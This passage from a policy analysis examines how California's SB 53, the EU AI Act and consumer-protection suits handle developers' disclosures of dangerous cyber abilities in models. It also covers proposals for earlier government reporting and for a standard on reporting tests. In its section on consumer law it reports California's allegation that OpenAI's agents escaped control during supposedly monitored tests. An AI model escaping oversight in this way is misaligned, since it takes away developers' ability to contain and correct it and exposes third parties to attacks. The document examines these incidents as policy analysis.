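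The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the complaint has apparently not led to a penalty. Fortune (2026) revisited the complaint in July, after the Hugging Face attack, when experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put these safeguards in place for internal use. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law required little more than adopting a safety plan, following it and being honest about it. The dispute suggests that even these requirements are hard to enforce when the developer both writes and interprets the plan.

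### What the EU receives, and what the public sees

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training is finished, but the notice doesn't have to describe what the model can do.

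The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in its Safety and Security chapter how to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

Signatories must assess the risk of "cyber offence", which the chapter describes as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including cases where a model makes attacks much easier for people to carry out. The description has no $1 billion minimum and does not require the model to act alone. It clearly covers the main danger from Mythos Preview, which is that a skilled person would use its exploits.

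By the time they place a model on the EU market, signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report. It contains:

- a description of the model and how the developer expects people to use it;
- the results of the risk assessment, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs in the tests;
- the safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators;
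- the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report on time. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security laws prevent this.

In its public account of Astra, OpenAI did not say how low the remaining risk had to be. The last item in the list would fill this important gap. The AI Office should receive a fuller justification, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

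Early access may count as placing a model on the market under the EU rules too. A developer does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Anthropic's free credits would therefore not by themselves exempt Project Glasswing, but whether the rules applied would also depend on whether any partner received the model in the EU. A developer could also delay its report by first giving the model to partners outside the EU.

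New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, instead of California's 15 days. As in California, the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

### Whether consumer law covers exaggerated danger

Governments and advocacy groups have used consumer-protection law against AI developers, but mostly over dangers that the companies allegedly hid. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

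California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored tests while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

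According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Whether the figure of 27 was misleading depends partly on whether OpenAI presented it as complete.

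OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the allegations, and at least one needs checking against OpenAI's August report. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but the report says an alert on OpenAI's own network led it to the connection.

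The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. One misleading statement would cost them $5,000 in total, and a million violations would cost $5 billion, so the penalty depends almost entirely on how many violations the court counts. The state is also asking for court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which may matter more than the penalty.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the summer's break-ins and similar incidents at several companies. The groups may have chosen this law partly because private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties.

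The same law could in principle apply to a developer that exaggerates how dangerous its model is. Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids "unfair, deceptive, untrue or misleading advertising" and does not distinguish between claims that make a product sound good and claims that make it sound frightening. A developer's warning that its model can break into almost anything may also persuade a security company to buy access, and if the warning is false, the company has paid for an ability it did not get.

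Under the reasoning in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a developer's blog post about a model it is selling could count as commercial speech, and so be subject to consumer law, even if the developer argues that its safety warning is a contribution to public debate. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that these could be commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The parties settled before any trial decided whether the claims were false.

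Most of the statements in the Mythos and Astra cases would still be hard to challenge. Courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on, and "step change" probably counts. A forecast that coming models will outpace defenders is an opinion about the future. Anthropic's count of 181 Firefox exploits is a specific factual claim, but nobody has shown it is false. The strongest challenge would be that the count is misleading, since Anthropic mentioned the missing browser protections only in a footnote and consumer law can cover true statements that mislead.

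A private plaintiff in California must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer who paid for access might qualify, but most people who were only worried by an exaggerated warning would have no claim under consumer law. Investors who sold cybersecurity shares after the March leak would have a much weaker case than a paying customer, because Anthropic had not chosen to publish the draft and was not selling them anything. Securities law suits investors better, and it already gives Anthropic reason to be careful in its prospectus.

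### Reporting dangerous abilities to government earlier

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed an earlier channel in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). It resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, except that people report a dangerous ability of an AI model instead of a flaw in a program. Developers and outside researchers would report these abilities to a coordinator in the US government as they discovered them. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass them to the agencies best able to prepare defenses.

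The proposal would have been useful in August 2025, when the security company XBOW got more alarming results from GPT-5 than OpenAI had. With a coordinator in place, XBOW could have sent the government the details of its system and results, and officials could have asked OpenAI to repeat the test. SB 53 has no equivalent. It lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a surprising test result does not count as one.

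A coordinator would help only if the agencies could act on what it sent them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and more warnings would not have given them more time to fix the rest. The coordinator would also hold a list of dangerous abilities that spies and criminals would want, so it would need better security than an ordinary reporting website.

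In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix propose telling governments about dangerous abilities even earlier. They would divide each ability into precursors, the lesser abilities a model would need first, and group these into zones by how close they are to a red line. A developer would tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as it found one in internal tests, before deployment. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models came closer to the line, and would share it with their counterparts abroad.

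OpenAI already had something like these precursors in the three skills it expected of a High model. In December 2025, it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model fell short on one of them, consistency. Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, OpenAI would have told CAISI or UK AISI which skills the model had and how close it was to the third. Officials would have learned far more from this than from the public warning that "each new model could reach" High, and they could have prepared for the February release.

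The main difficulty is choosing the right precursors. If attackers can do serious damage without one of the three skills, a government that waits for all three will wrongly believe it is safe. Public cyber defenders would not see this information unless the institutes shared it.

### A standard for reporting tests

The STREAM standard, by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues (2025), deals with a different problem, which is that readers often can't interpret the test results that developers publish. Its intended audience is anyone who reads a model report, and developers would follow it when they publish one, usually at release. It asks them to explain:

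- how the test relates to a real threat;
- how they built and scored it;
- which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities;
- how the model scored and how uncertain the score is;
- how people or other models performed on the same test;
- how the results led to the developer's conclusion, and what results would have changed it.

The final item would have made OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex much more useful by requiring OpenAI to give the pass mark for CVE-Bench, a test that the model passed and its predecessor apparently failed by a small margin. Readers also could not tell whether OpenAI had chosen the mark before seeing the scores.

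McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological tests, so it would need changes to cover cyber tests. A biology test often compares a model's answers with those of experts. For a hacking test, readers also need to know which protections were switched on, whether anyone was defending the network, how many tokens the model could use, and whether the flaws were already public. Some of these details could help attackers if the target still had unfixed flaws, but publishing the settings of a test on an old version of Firefox could not do much harm.

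A developer could follow a reporting standard and still choose an easy test or leave embarrassing results unpublished. SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments a developer carries out under its own framework. A reporting standard would therefore work best alongside a rule that developers list every cyber test they ran on the released model, including those whose results they have good reason to withhold.
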